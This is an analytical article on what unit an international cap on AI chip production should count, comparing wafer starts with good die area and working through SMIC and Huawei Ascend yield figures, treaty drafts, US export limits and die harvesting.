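# Wafer starts or good die area: what a cap on AI chip production should count

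## What would a cap on AI chips count, and where in the factory?

AI chips are processors built for the very large volumes of arithmetic that training and running AI models require. Nvidia designs most of them, and a handful of factories, called fabs, make them. Since 2025 a few groups of researchers who want governments to slow or halt the most advanced AI development have proposed an international agreement that would limit how many such chips a country, or the whole world, may produce each year. A limit needs a unit, and chip production offers several. Two serious candidates are the number of silicon wafers that enter an advanced production line and the total area of the chips on those wafers that turn out to work. Where yields are high and steady, the two rise and fall together. They come apart at a fab like those of SMIC, which in mid-2026 was China's only volume maker of 7nm-class chips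 and which loses a large part of each wafer to defects. (7nm-class here means SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes, which do without the extreme-ultraviolet, or EUV, lithography machines that its foreign rivals use.)

Researchers single out chips largely because governments can count them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that tests of a finished AI model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, whereas computing power is a measurable input that every large training run needs. Chip production also depends on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore conclude that governments could follow every new chip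 from the fab onward and, as a last resort, stop production altogether. The argument applies less well to China because SMIC's 7nm-class lines don't depend on EUV machines, though China's reliance on a single volume producer is also a bottleneck.

Limiting production also matters even when inspectors already watch every existing chip, because a state that leaves an agreement keeps its fabs and whatever it has stored. The more it has of both, the faster it can raise its output. Writers on arms control call this rapid increase "breakout".

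### From blank wafer to finished chip

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. Fabs usually move wafers in sealed carriers that each hold a lot of 25. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering the production line, and fabs quote their capacity in wafer starts per month. The only earlier point to count is the purchase of blank wafers, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments could restrict.

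On an advanced process, the wafer then spends roughly three months in the fab, sometimes more. Machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light, etch, implant and polish, repeating this over hundreds of steps. They build the transistors first and then the wiring on top. A fab without EUV has to split its finest patterns over several exposures, which adds steps. Some wafers break or pass through a faulty tool, and the fab scraps them. Line yield is the share of started wafers that finish the process.

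The lithography machines print the same circuit repeatedly in a grid. Each rectangle with a complete circuit is a die. Dies for AI chips are often around 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one shot, so a wafer has room for only about 60. The complete dies on a wafer, working or not, are its gross dies. Their number depends on the size of the die and the geometry of the wafer, not on quality.

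Manufacturers first find out which dies work at wafer sort, when a tester lowers fine needles onto each die on the still-whole wafer and runs electrical tests. A die that passes is a good die. The die yield is the number of good dies as a share of gross dies on the tested wafers, and it falls as defects become denser and as dies get larger. A cap needs a rule for what counts as passing, because manufacturers also switch off the faulty parts of some dies and sell them as lower-grade products. Good die area is the number of good dies multiplied by the area of one die. Counting area instead of dies prevents a maker from changing its total simply by cutting the same silicon into more or fewer pieces. Good die area doesn't measure computing power, because a square centimetre of SMIC's silicon does less computation than a square centimetre from TSMC's newest process.

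After sort, a saw or laser cuts the wafer apart. Good dies go to packaging or into a die bank, a stock of unpackaged dies. For a typical AI chip, the packaging plant mounts one or more logic dies on a thin slab of wiring next to stacks of HBM, which memory makers produce on their own wafers. A bad joint can ruin dies that passed at sort. Final test then powers up the complete package and checks its speed and memory. A package that passes is what a buyer would call a chip.

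The table follows 1,000 wafers through this sequence at a hypothetical fab and packaging plant, using round figures. The fab scraps 5% of its wafers, prints 60 dies of 800 square millimetres on each and passes half of the dies at sort. The packaging plant puts two dies in each chip and loses 4% of the chips.

| Point in the sequence | What a count would record | Result for 1,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
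| Entry to the line | Wafer starts | 1,000 |
| End of the line | Wafers that escaped scrapping | 950 |
| Wafer sort | Gross dies | 57,000 |
| Wafer sort | Good dies | 28,500 |
| Wafer sort | Good die area | 22.8 square metres |
| Packaging | Assembled packages | 14,250 |
| Final test | Finished chips | 13,680 |

The blank wafers had a combined area of about 70.7 square metres, and a little under a third of that became good dies. All of these figures describe the same production run. An agreement that capped "chips" at 20,000 would forbid the run if a chip means a die, but allow it if a chip means a package.

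Where a cap counts production also determines when it counts it. A wafer started in November reaches wafer sort around February, so an annual cap on wafer starts would count it in one year and a cap on good die area would count it in the next. Counting at final test is worse, because a manufacturer can store good dies indefinitely before packaging them, and a state could stockpile many of them without adding to its count of finished chips. A shortage of HBM would create the same stockpile unintentionally. This is the main reason to count at an earlier stage than the finished chip.

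Counting early in production makes it harder to tell AI chips from other chips, because advanced lines also make phone processors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. But manufacturers add HBM only at packaging. At wafer sort an inspector could still examine the circuit layout, but at a wafer start the wafer is blank. A cap on wafer starts must therefore either cover every wafer on an advanced line, including those for phone chips, or rely on the fab's record of what each lot will become.

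### What the proposals would limit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full treaty text with commentary. The institute is a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Article VI requires monitoring of chip production from fabrication onward, covering the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Paragraph 7 lets an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, limit "total annual production of AI chips". The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. The text has no unit for the limits, and since the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China would have to agree on one.

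Article II of the draft agreement doesn't settle what counts as one chip. It defines AI chips as specialised integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations, and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. A single die is an integrated circuit, and in ordinary speech so is a package with two of them. The article also defines a unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion half-precision operations per second. The draft uses this unit to decide which clusters of chips must sit in monitored facilities (anything above 16 H100-equivalents). An annual production limit in H100-equivalents would be easy to write, and it would be closer than area to what the agreement is concerned with. But inspectors would need to know each product's performance to apply it, and it would still leave open where in the factory to count.

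Under Article V of the draft, broken or defective AI chips count as working ones until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. If negotiators applied that rule to production, every gross die would count until someone had witnessed the scrapping of the bad ones. Article VIII restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips, and it's unclear whether a fab would violate it merely by raising its yield.

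Paragraph 7 also has two stated purposes that are in tension, to prevent "excess chip production capacity" from building up and to prevent stockpiling. Capacity depends on machines, and the industry measures it in wafer starts. A stockpile consists of chips or banked dies. A limit on annual output restrains stockpiling but doesn't reduce capacity, because a fab that runs half empty all year can return to full production the month its government withdraws from the agreement. Scher and colleagues deal with capacity partly by other means, above all by requiring the Council's consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment. Someone drafting the missing unit would have to decide which of the two dangers the cap is meant to prevent.

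Their commentary also discusses a ban on all new AI chip production, as do the nearly identical notes on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by two of the institute's leading figures. Under a ban, the choice of unit mostly stops mattering, because the limit is zero whether it counts wafers or good dies. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chip. Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production because they expect large benefits from permitted uses of AI.

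Al Ramiah and colleagues are more definite about what to count. They want ceilings on the number of high-performance chips, with national quotas under an international agreement and a licence for each manufacturer. A chip would qualify by its computing density, its memory bandwidth or its results on standard benchmarks, all of which describe a finished product. Verification, however, would start earlier in production. Chipmakers would log each wafer batch on a tamper-proof digital ledger, and national regulators with international inspection teams would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. A separate registry of production volumes would be checked against the fabs' output logs. The quota is therefore set in chips but the ledger is kept in wafers, and the paper gives no rule for converting between them. With the invented figures above, 1,000 logged wafers would correspond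 to 13,680 chips, but the same log could correspond to 20,000 if the fab's yield were better than it had declared.

The historical models that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite differ in whether they limit inputs or output, though the paper doesn't point this out. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets production quotas for controlled drugs by weight of the drug, and OPEC sets oil quotas in barrels, so both limit output. The third model, the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, worked largely by paying farmers to leave land unplanted. Land is an input, like wafers, and a farmer can grow more on each acre.

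Proposals about inspection show the same split. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says a fab inspection might confirm, for example, that the fab produces only "a maximum number of chips". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has inspectors check that a fab has "the manufacturing capacity claimed", which points towards wafer starts. It also has them audit inventory, which is how they would find a die bank.

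Caps remain a minority idea even among people who want strong agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that describe enforcement or verification in substantial detail. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it (Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues). These two are not very independent, because Al Ramiah and colleagues drew most of their mechanisms from earlier work at Scher's institute. The comparison also excludes papers that introduce only a single policy, so it would miss a paper devoted to caps alone.

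### Limits that governments have set or considered

Governments already set numerical limits on trade in AI chips, and these limits count finished products. The main example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. It opened the way for licensed sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, on conditions that include a limit on volume. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. The operative text, which exporters must satisfy, applies the 50% to aggregate total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Exporters must also report how many units they have shipped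 in the United States. For a single product with one specification, the two versions set the same limit because every unit has the same performance. They could differ if the product changed over time, and the Bureau asks exporters to explain any change in specifications.

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reads the limit as a number of chips. Analysts estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so he puts the ceiling for China at around 1 million, with potentially another million of the older H100s. Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers, but the Bureau does not express this requirement in wafers or any other number. McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove that an exporter had knowingly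 made a false certification. The rule therefore gives designers of a production cap an example of a numerical limit on finished chips, but not on foundry capacity.

Two other American ideas from March 2026 also use chips as the unit. Officials had discussed letting each Chinese company buy no more than 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same total, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Counting the two chips equally is reasonable because their capabilities are similar, but it would be much less reasonable under a national production cap that covered large and small designs from several companies. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters story, describes draft rules for exports worldwide that would demand more of buyers as orders grew. Even installations of fewer than 1,000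 chips might need a licence, orders of up to 100,000 would need assurances between governments, and at 200,000 the United States might require investment in American data centres or security guarantees.

Counting finished chips suits an export rule because the chip crosses a border as a finished product, the seller has an invoice, and the rule doesn't need to cover dies stockpiled in the exporting country. The January rule also requires an independent laboratory to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States. A production cap on China would have none of these advantages at the factory, and it would have to cover stockpiled dies.

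As far as news coverage shows, no government had officially proposed a cap on AI chip production by late November 2026. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) listed the AI topics as warnings about safety problems, ways of testing advanced systems and the management of misuse ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese orders for it were few (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If so, Chinese buyers were far below the 50% limit. Trump told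 the summit that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence but did not mention chip output.

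## How much good die area does one wafer give, and how much at SMIC?

It would hardly matter whether an agreement counted wafer starts or good die area if everyone knew how much good die area one wafer gives, because negotiators could convert a limit on one into a limit on the other. Good die area per wafer started is the product of four numbers: the share of started wafers that survive the production line, the number of complete dies on each wafer, the share of those dies that work, and the area of one die. An outsider can buy a chip, measure its die and calculate how many would fit on a wafer. The share of dies that work is much harder to learn. SMIC doesn't publish it, and outside estimates for its large AI dies range from 20% to 50%.

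### How many dies fit on a wafer

Engineers usually estimate gross dies with this formula:

N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here N is the number of gross dies, d the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, ignoring waste at the edge. The second term subtracts the approximate number of dies that the edge cuts through, which is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

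Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, has the best-documented large die that SMIC makes. The Washington think tank CSIS puts its area at 665.61 square millimetres in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by the die area gives 106.2, and subtracting 25.8 for dies lost at the edge leaves about 80 gross dies. CSIS also estimates roughly 80. These dies cover about 532 of the wafer's 707 square centimetres, so even a fab with no defects would lose about a quarter of the wafer because of its round edge.

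Real wafers hold slightly fewer dies than the formula gives, because it ignores the lanes where the saw cuts and a rim of a few millimetres that fabs can't use. Morgan Stanley counts 78 dies of the 910B on a wafer, Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The formula gives about 77 if the outer 3 mm is unusable. Differences of this size matter little compared with the uncertainty about yield.

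### How defects turn into yield

A die fails when a fault such as a dust particle or a gap in a wire lands where the circuit can't tolerate it. The defect density, D, is the average number of these killer defects per square centimetre. Multiplying it by the die's area A, also in square centimetres, gives the average number of defects per die. If defects fall at random and independently of each other, the number on any one die follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance that a die has none is:

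Y = e^(−A × D)

If a wafer has as many killer defects as dies, some dies will have two or three defects and others none, so the yield is still e⁻¹, or 37%.

The formula also gives the defect density implied by a given yield. If 40% of 910B dies are good, the implied density is about 0.14 per square centimetre. Then 32 of the wafer's 80 dies are good, and their total area is about 213 square centimetres, or 30% of the wafer's surface. At a 20% yield, the implied density is 0.24, only 16 dies are good, and the same wafer start gives half as much good die area, about 106 square centimetres.

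Defects reduce the yield of large dies more than small ones because die area is in the exponent of the yield formula. Cutting the defect density by 0.01 per square centimetre would give SMIC about 7% more good 910B dies from the same wafers, but only 1.4% more good dies of 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone processor.

In practice defects cluster. A scratch or a badly cleaned chamber ruins several neighbouring dies and leaves the rest alone. At a density of 0.14, a wafer of 910B dies has about 75 killer defects. If they land independently, roughly 48 dies fail, but if most of them lie along a few scratches, many fewer do. Engineers allow for this with the negative binomial model:

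Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

Smaller values of α mean that defects cluster more tightly. As α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson one. Values around 2 or 3 are common. With α at 2 and a density of 0.14, the 910B's yield would be 47%, against 39% under the Poisson formula.

An outsider who starts from a reported yield faces the opposite effect. A 40% yield with α at 2 implies a defect density of about 0.17 instead of 0.14, because some clustered defects land on dies that have already failed. The good area is still 213 square centimetres when the die's yield is known. The difference in density matters when someone uses that yield to predict the yield of a die of another size.

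### Which yield is it?

Press reports use "yield" for at least four quantities. The published figures for SMIC all describe a share of dies or chips, so none includes line yield, the share of started wafers that are finished. Any conversion from wafer starts to good die area needs line yield too. If SMIC scrapped 5% of its wafers, like the hypothetical fab in the previous section, a die yield of 40% would give about 202 square centimetres of good area per wafer started, compared with 213 if it scrapped none.

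Die yield depends on what counts as good. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on a 910B wafer are fully functional, meaning that they have no defects or none that reduces performance. An unknown share of the others work with degraded performance, and the rest don't work. On this account, SMIC's yield of fully working dies is about 20%, and its yield of all usable dies is higher, but nobody has published that figure. Which yield an agreement would use depends on its rule for partly working dies, which the next section covers.

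Package yield is the share of assembled packages that pass the final test. It matters for the Ascend 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package with stacks of memory. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. Epoch AI, a research institute that published a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia in 2026, assumes 80% in its model of Huawei's output.

Packaging plants use only dies that have passed testing at wafer sort, so the die yield should not be squared for a chip with two dies. At a die yield of 40%, a wafer with 80 dies gives 32 good ones, which make 16 packages, of which 12 survive packaging. If a plant paired untested dies at random, the 80 dies would make 40 packages, but only 16% of them, about six, would have two good dies, and five would survive packaging. Testing first more than doubles the output and avoids wasting a good die and expensive memory in a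 package with a bad die.

One fab could therefore truthfully report three yields for the 910C: 40% for dies, 75% for packages, and 30% overall, because a wafer gives 12 finished chips and a perfect one would give 40.

Yield is squared, however, if dies are joined before they are tested. Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding, and Epoch AI expects the technique to reach the Ascend line in 2030. One way of stacking bonds two whole wafers together, so a good die may end up on top of a defective one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks will. With dies of 800 square millimetres and the same defect density, only about 1% of the stacks would work, before counting bonding failures. Bonding single dies onto a wafer avoids this problem, because the plant can pick dies that have passed testing.

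### What the published figures for SMIC measured

The 20% figure first circulated in 2024, when Chosun Biz, a Korean business daily, reported that four out of five Ascend 910B processors from SMIC were defective, or perhaps only that they had defects. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* pointed out that translation programs rendered the Korean both ways. The difference matters because a chip with a defect can often run with part of it switched off. Tom's Hardware thought a total yield of 20% unlikely because production would make no financial sense. It guessed that a fifth of the dies were perfect and that many of the others could be sold at lower performance.

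The financial argument is weaker than it looks. The Financial Times later reported that the Ascend line first became profitable when its yield approached 40%, so Huawei had been willing to make the chips at a loss. Tom's Hardware also assumed a die only slightly larger than the 456 square millimetres of the original Ascend 910. At that size, a 20% yield would imply a defect density of 0.35 per square centimetre, which is very bad for a process in volume production. At the die's actual size of 665 square millimetres, the same yield implies 0.24.

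In November 2024 Reuters reported a 20% yield for the 910C, which Huawei was preparing to mass-produce. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) summarises the story and adds that the older 910B reportedly yielded 50%. The two figures can't both be die yields from the same process at the same time, since the 910C is made of 910B dies. They would be consistent if each 910C combined two untested dies, each with a 50% yield, in a packaging step with an 80% yield, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The two figures may have come from different people, or the 910C figure may describe early trial runs.

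The Financial Times reported a higher figure in February 2025, a yield "close to 40 per cent", double the level of about a year before. Wccftech quotes the sentence, which cites two people with knowledge of the matter and defines yield as the percentage of functional chips made on the production line. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) adds that Huawei was aiming for 60%, which the Financial Times described as the industry standard for similar chips. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* applies the 40% figure to the 910C, but the quoted sentence refers only to Huawei's "latest AI chips". All three accounts go back to the same two people, so they are not independent evidence.

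The die yield implied by the 40% figure depends on whether those "chips" were dies or packages. If a wafer gave 40% of the 40 finished 910Cs that a perfect wafer could supply, and a quarter of packages failed, the die yield would have been about 53%.

Some yields reported for the 910C may describe the packaging of dies made by TSMC, not SMIC. Huawei obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies. Government officials told CSIS that it got more than 2 million, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number above 2.9 million. A teardown reportedly found TSMC dies inside the 910C.

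In March 2025, CSIS's sources rejected the Financial Times figure and said the true yield was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted degraded dies together with fully functional ones, which would explain the gap. If so, about 16 dies on each wafer were fully functional and another 16 worked with reduced performance. This is plausible, but it is CSIS's guess, and it would not explain the newspaper's claim that the yield had doubled within a year.

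CSIS also puts SMIC's yield on the processors for Huawei's Mate phones between 50% and 70%, which provides a rough test of its 20% figure for the 910B. Epoch AI gives the area of one of these processors, the Kirin 9020, as 137 square millimetres. Under the Poisson formula, phone yields of 50% to 70% imply a 910B yield of 3% to 18%. With clustered defects (α at 2), they imply 11% to 26%, which includes CSIS's 20%. A 910B yield of 40% would imply, under both formulas, that 80% or more of the phone dies work, which is above the range CSIS heard. The phone figures therefore fit a 20% yield of fully working dies better than 40%, although the test isn't independent, because both figures come from CSIS and perhaps from the same people.

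Later estimates of yield did not settle on a higher number. A 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast put the 910B's yield at 30% by the end of that year and 70% by 2027. Zafar took these figures from a snippet shared on social media, and they are inputs to a revenue forecast, so it's hard to know how much the bank learned from SMIC and how much it assumed. Bloomberg then reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, which SMIC makes on the same N+2 process. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, which relays the figure, explains that a die can fail by missing its speed or voltage targets as well as by having a defect, and that Cambricon could sell some of the failures as lesser products. The 20% figure isn't enough to calculate a defect density without the area of those dies.

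Patel and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, call SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor and describe their own estimates as conservative. They stress how much small gains in yield would add. One extra percentage point adds 0.8 of a good 910B die per wafer, or almost 200,000 good dies a year at 20,000 wafers a month, the most that their baseline scenario allots to Ascend.

The table collects the figures. Its last column applies each yield to 80 dies of the 910B's size, and leaves out line yield.

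| Published | Origin | Product | Yield | What the figure seems to count | Good die area per wafer, in square cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chosun Biz | 910B | 20% | Working dies, or dies without any defect | 106 |
| November 2024 | Reuters | 910C | 20% | Dies or packages; unclear | 106 if dies |
| November 2024 | Earlier reports that Trivium China cites | 910B | 50% | Not stated | 266 |
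| February 2025 | Financial Times | Huawei's latest AI chips | Nearly 40% | "Functional" chips | 213 |
| March 2025 | CSIS | 910B | About 20% | Fully functional dies | 106 |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 910B | 30% | Forecast for the end of 2025 | 160 |
| Late 2025 | Bloomberg | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Dies that meet their targets | Die size unknown |

CSIS's 20% is the most useful of these figures for fully working dies in early 2025, because CSIS states the die size, the number of dies on the wafer and what its source counted as good. The Financial Times's 40% is a reasonable figure for all dies that Huawei could use, but there is little evidence that the newspaper meant it that way. A negotiator in 2025 would have had to assume that one finished wafer of 910B dies held anywhere from 106 to 213 square centimetres of good die area, and would have needed SMIC's own test data to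 narrow the range.

### How far behind TSMC is that?

In 2020, when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7nm process, about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. The Financial Times's figure for Huawei is almost the same, but the dies were different sizes. Nvidia's large 7nm chip that year was the A100, with a die of 826 square millimetres. If the 41.5% refers to the A100, TSMC's defect density in 2020 was about 0.11 per square centimetre. CSIS also says that Apple's A12 phone processor yielded more than 90% at roughly the same defect rate. This is consistent with a density of 0.11, which predicts a 91% yield for the A12's die of about 83 square millimetres.

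At a defect density of 0.11, a little under half of 910B dies would have been free of defects. SMIC's defect density in 2025 was therefore about 30% higher than TSMC's had been five years earlier if SMIC's yield was 40%, or more than twice as high if its yield was 20%.

The gap with TSMC's later processes is wider. Austin Lyons of the research firm Creative Strategies compared Huawei's yield with an estimated 60% for Nvidia's H100, according to Benzinga's French-language report on the Financial Times story. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so a 60% yield implies a defect density of about 0.06 per square centimetre. Huawei's 60% target is for a smaller die and implies 0.08, so TSMC's process would still be noticeably cleaner if Huawei reached that target.

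The comparison also casts doubt on Morgan Stanley's 70% for 2027. A 70% yield on 910B dies would require a defect density of about 0.05, lower than even the H100 estimate implies for TSMC. CSIS expects SMIC's yield to rise well above 20% as the company gets more equipment and practice. But it doesn't expect SMIC to match TSMC's best 7nm yields, because TSMC got those with EUV machines, which China can't buy. Morgan Stanley's figure would be more plausible if it included partly working dies.

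SMIC's defect density is higher for several reasons. Without EUV, SMIC needs extra exposures, and each one can add defects. CSIS reports that shortages of inspection and measurement tools have kept SMIC from finding and fixing the sources of its defects. According to Tom's Hardware, Chosun Biz reported that SMIC's machines break down more often because sanctions have made foreign suppliers reluctant to service them. Low volume also slows SMIC's progress in reducing defects, since engineers improve a process largely by running wafers through it.

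### Why a smaller die gives more good area

All the figures so far are for a fixed die size, but the chip's designer chooses that size. Huawei used two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C, but two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026.

A 300 mm wafer holds 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the density that a 40% yield implies, 57% of them work. That makes about 82 good dies and 327 square centimetres of good area, about 50% more than the 910B's 213 from the same wafer at the same defect density. Smaller dies give more good area because they fit the round wafer better, covering 81% of it instead of 75%, and because each defect destroys less silicon.

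The table repeats the calculation for four die sizes, using the Poisson formula and the same density for all of them. (For the 910B it keeps the 40% yield from which the density came.)

| Die | Area, in square mm | Gross dies | Die yield | Good dies | Good die area per wafer, in square cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (Kirin 9020) | 137 | 459 | 83% | 379 | 519 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 57% | 82 | 327 |
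| Ascend 910B | 665 | 80 | 40% | 32 | 213 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 64 | 33% | 21 | 167 |

Good die area per wafer thus depends on the product as well as the fab. SMIC could triple it by switching a line from the largest AI dies to phone processors, without improving its process. Patel and colleagues say SMIC had put a relatively small part of its capacity into Ascend dies because phone processors made better business sense at its yields.

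Clustered defects would slightly reduce the advantage of smaller dies. With α at 2 and the 910B's yield still at 40%, a wafer would give about 314 square centimetres of good 950 dies instead of 327. The advantage grows as defect density rises. If SMIC's defect density were 0.24, which a 20% yield for the 910B implies, a wafer would give about 219 square centimetres of good 950 dies, about twice the 106 for the 910B.

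Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die because of yield. It notes that many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, where large dies are expensive to make. Huawei hasn't confirmed this, but the arithmetic supports it. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* makes the same argument about Chinese chip designers in general, predicting that smaller dies and advanced packaging will give them reasonable yields and large volumes. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that an apparent regression in Huawei's chips may mean that SMIC and other Chinese fabs are struggling to make powerful chips at scale.

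A wafer with 32 good 910B dies supplies 16 pairs for the 910C. A wafer with 82 good 950 dies supplies 41 pairs, or about two and a half times as many chips before packaging losses, although the good die area is only half again as large. With the same number of wafer starts, measured production would therefore rise sharply if an agreement counted chips, rise moderately if it counted good die area, and stay the same if it counted wafer starts.

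Huawei can't keep shrinking its dies indefinitely. Two smaller dies hold fewer transistors than two large ones, and splitting a chip into more pieces creates more joints that can fail in packaging. The trend toward smaller dies may also reverse. Huawei's published plans call for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, while the next SMIC process is expected to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain will have to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. It also describes a purported image of one version of the 950, with what appear to be separate dies for input and output on either side of the two compute dies. An agreement that counted good die area would need a rule on whether to include such dies.

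The 327 square centimetres also assume that the N+2 yields above apply to the 950, which nobody outside SMIC and Huawei can check. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 on N+3, a newer process, and no published report appears to have given a yield for its dies by autumn 2026. Analysts have looked closely at another N+3 chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* confirmed that SMIC made it on N+3, which it describes as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that N+3 has about the same transistor density as TSMC's N6, a refined 7nm-class process, but needs far more aggressive use of multiple exposures and doesn't match N6 in maturity or cost. Teardowns like these can't show yield, because the chips in phones on sale have already passed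 their tests.

The remaining evidence is forecasts and rumours about a process that the press called SMIC's 5nm. Before production began, a Korean report, reposted on SemiWiki's forum in *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, forecast a yield of about 30%. Wccftech reported a tipster's claim of 60% to 70%, which another leaker dismissed as invented. Neither figure means much without a die size. A 30% yield implies a defect density of 0.86 per square centimetre if the die is the 140 square millimetres of the Kirin 9030, but only 0.18 if it is the size of the 910B's. If the tipster was right and meant the Kirin 9030, the 950's larger die would yield between 23% and 36%, and a wafer would give 130 to 210 square centimetres of good area, well short of 327.

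The 950's smaller die increases the good area per wafer only if N+3's defect density is not much higher than N+2's. If N+3 has more than about 0.25 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of 950 dies gives no more good area than a wafer of 910B dies gave at a 40% yield.

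## Does a die with faulty parts switched off count as good?

The yield formulas in the previous section treat any die with a killer defect as dead, but makers sell some of these dies with the faulty parts switched off, a practice called die harvesting. The good die area on a wafer therefore depends on both the fab and how an agreement defines "good". For a die like the Ascend 910B, the definition could change that area by about three quarters.

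### Why an AI die can lose a core

Most of the computing on an AI chip happens in many copies of the same block. Huawei calls this block an AI core, and in its newer chips each core combines a unit for multiplying matrices with two units for simpler operations on lists of numbers. Nvidia's nearest equivalent is the streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Software can spread its work over whichever cores are available, so a die with one faulty core can still run the same programs, but a little more slowly. A defect makes the whole die unusable if it is in a circuit that every core needs and that has no duplicate.

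Designers plan for dead cores by putting more cores on each die than the product needs. After wafer sort, the maker disables the cores that failed. If a die has fewer faults than spares, the maker also disables some working cores, so that every chip sold under one name has the same number. Buyers want uniform chips because a large job usually runs on many at once, and one slow chip holds up the others. Small differences in core count can also matter when several users share a single chip. According to Huawei's manual *Virtualization Rules*, a 32-core chip can host two 16-core slices, but a 30-core chip can host only one.

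*Theseus* (2024), a study of wafer-sized AI chips, notes that each spare core takes up area and reduces the computing power the design could otherwise offer. A working core must also be able to exchange data with the others, so *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) accepts a simulated die only if enough of its good cores remain connected. It also adds a spare router to each row of the on-chip network.

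### What Nvidia and Huawei switch off

Nvidia's white paper on the H100 describes a full die with 144 SMs on 814 square millimetres. The version for Nvidia's own server boards has 132 of them switched on, and the version on a standard PCIe card has 114. Both versions use 50 of the die's 60 megabytes of shared cache and five of the six memory stacks it can support, so Nvidia can tolerate some faults outside the SMs too.

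Nvidia doesn't say why it leaves these parts off. It may disable some of them on the PCIe card to save power, since the card has a limit of 350 watts. But the white paper lists the card with "7 or 8" of the die's eight large clusters of SMs, so two cards with the same name can have different parts disabled. That is what one would expect if Nvidia switches off whichever parts are faulty.

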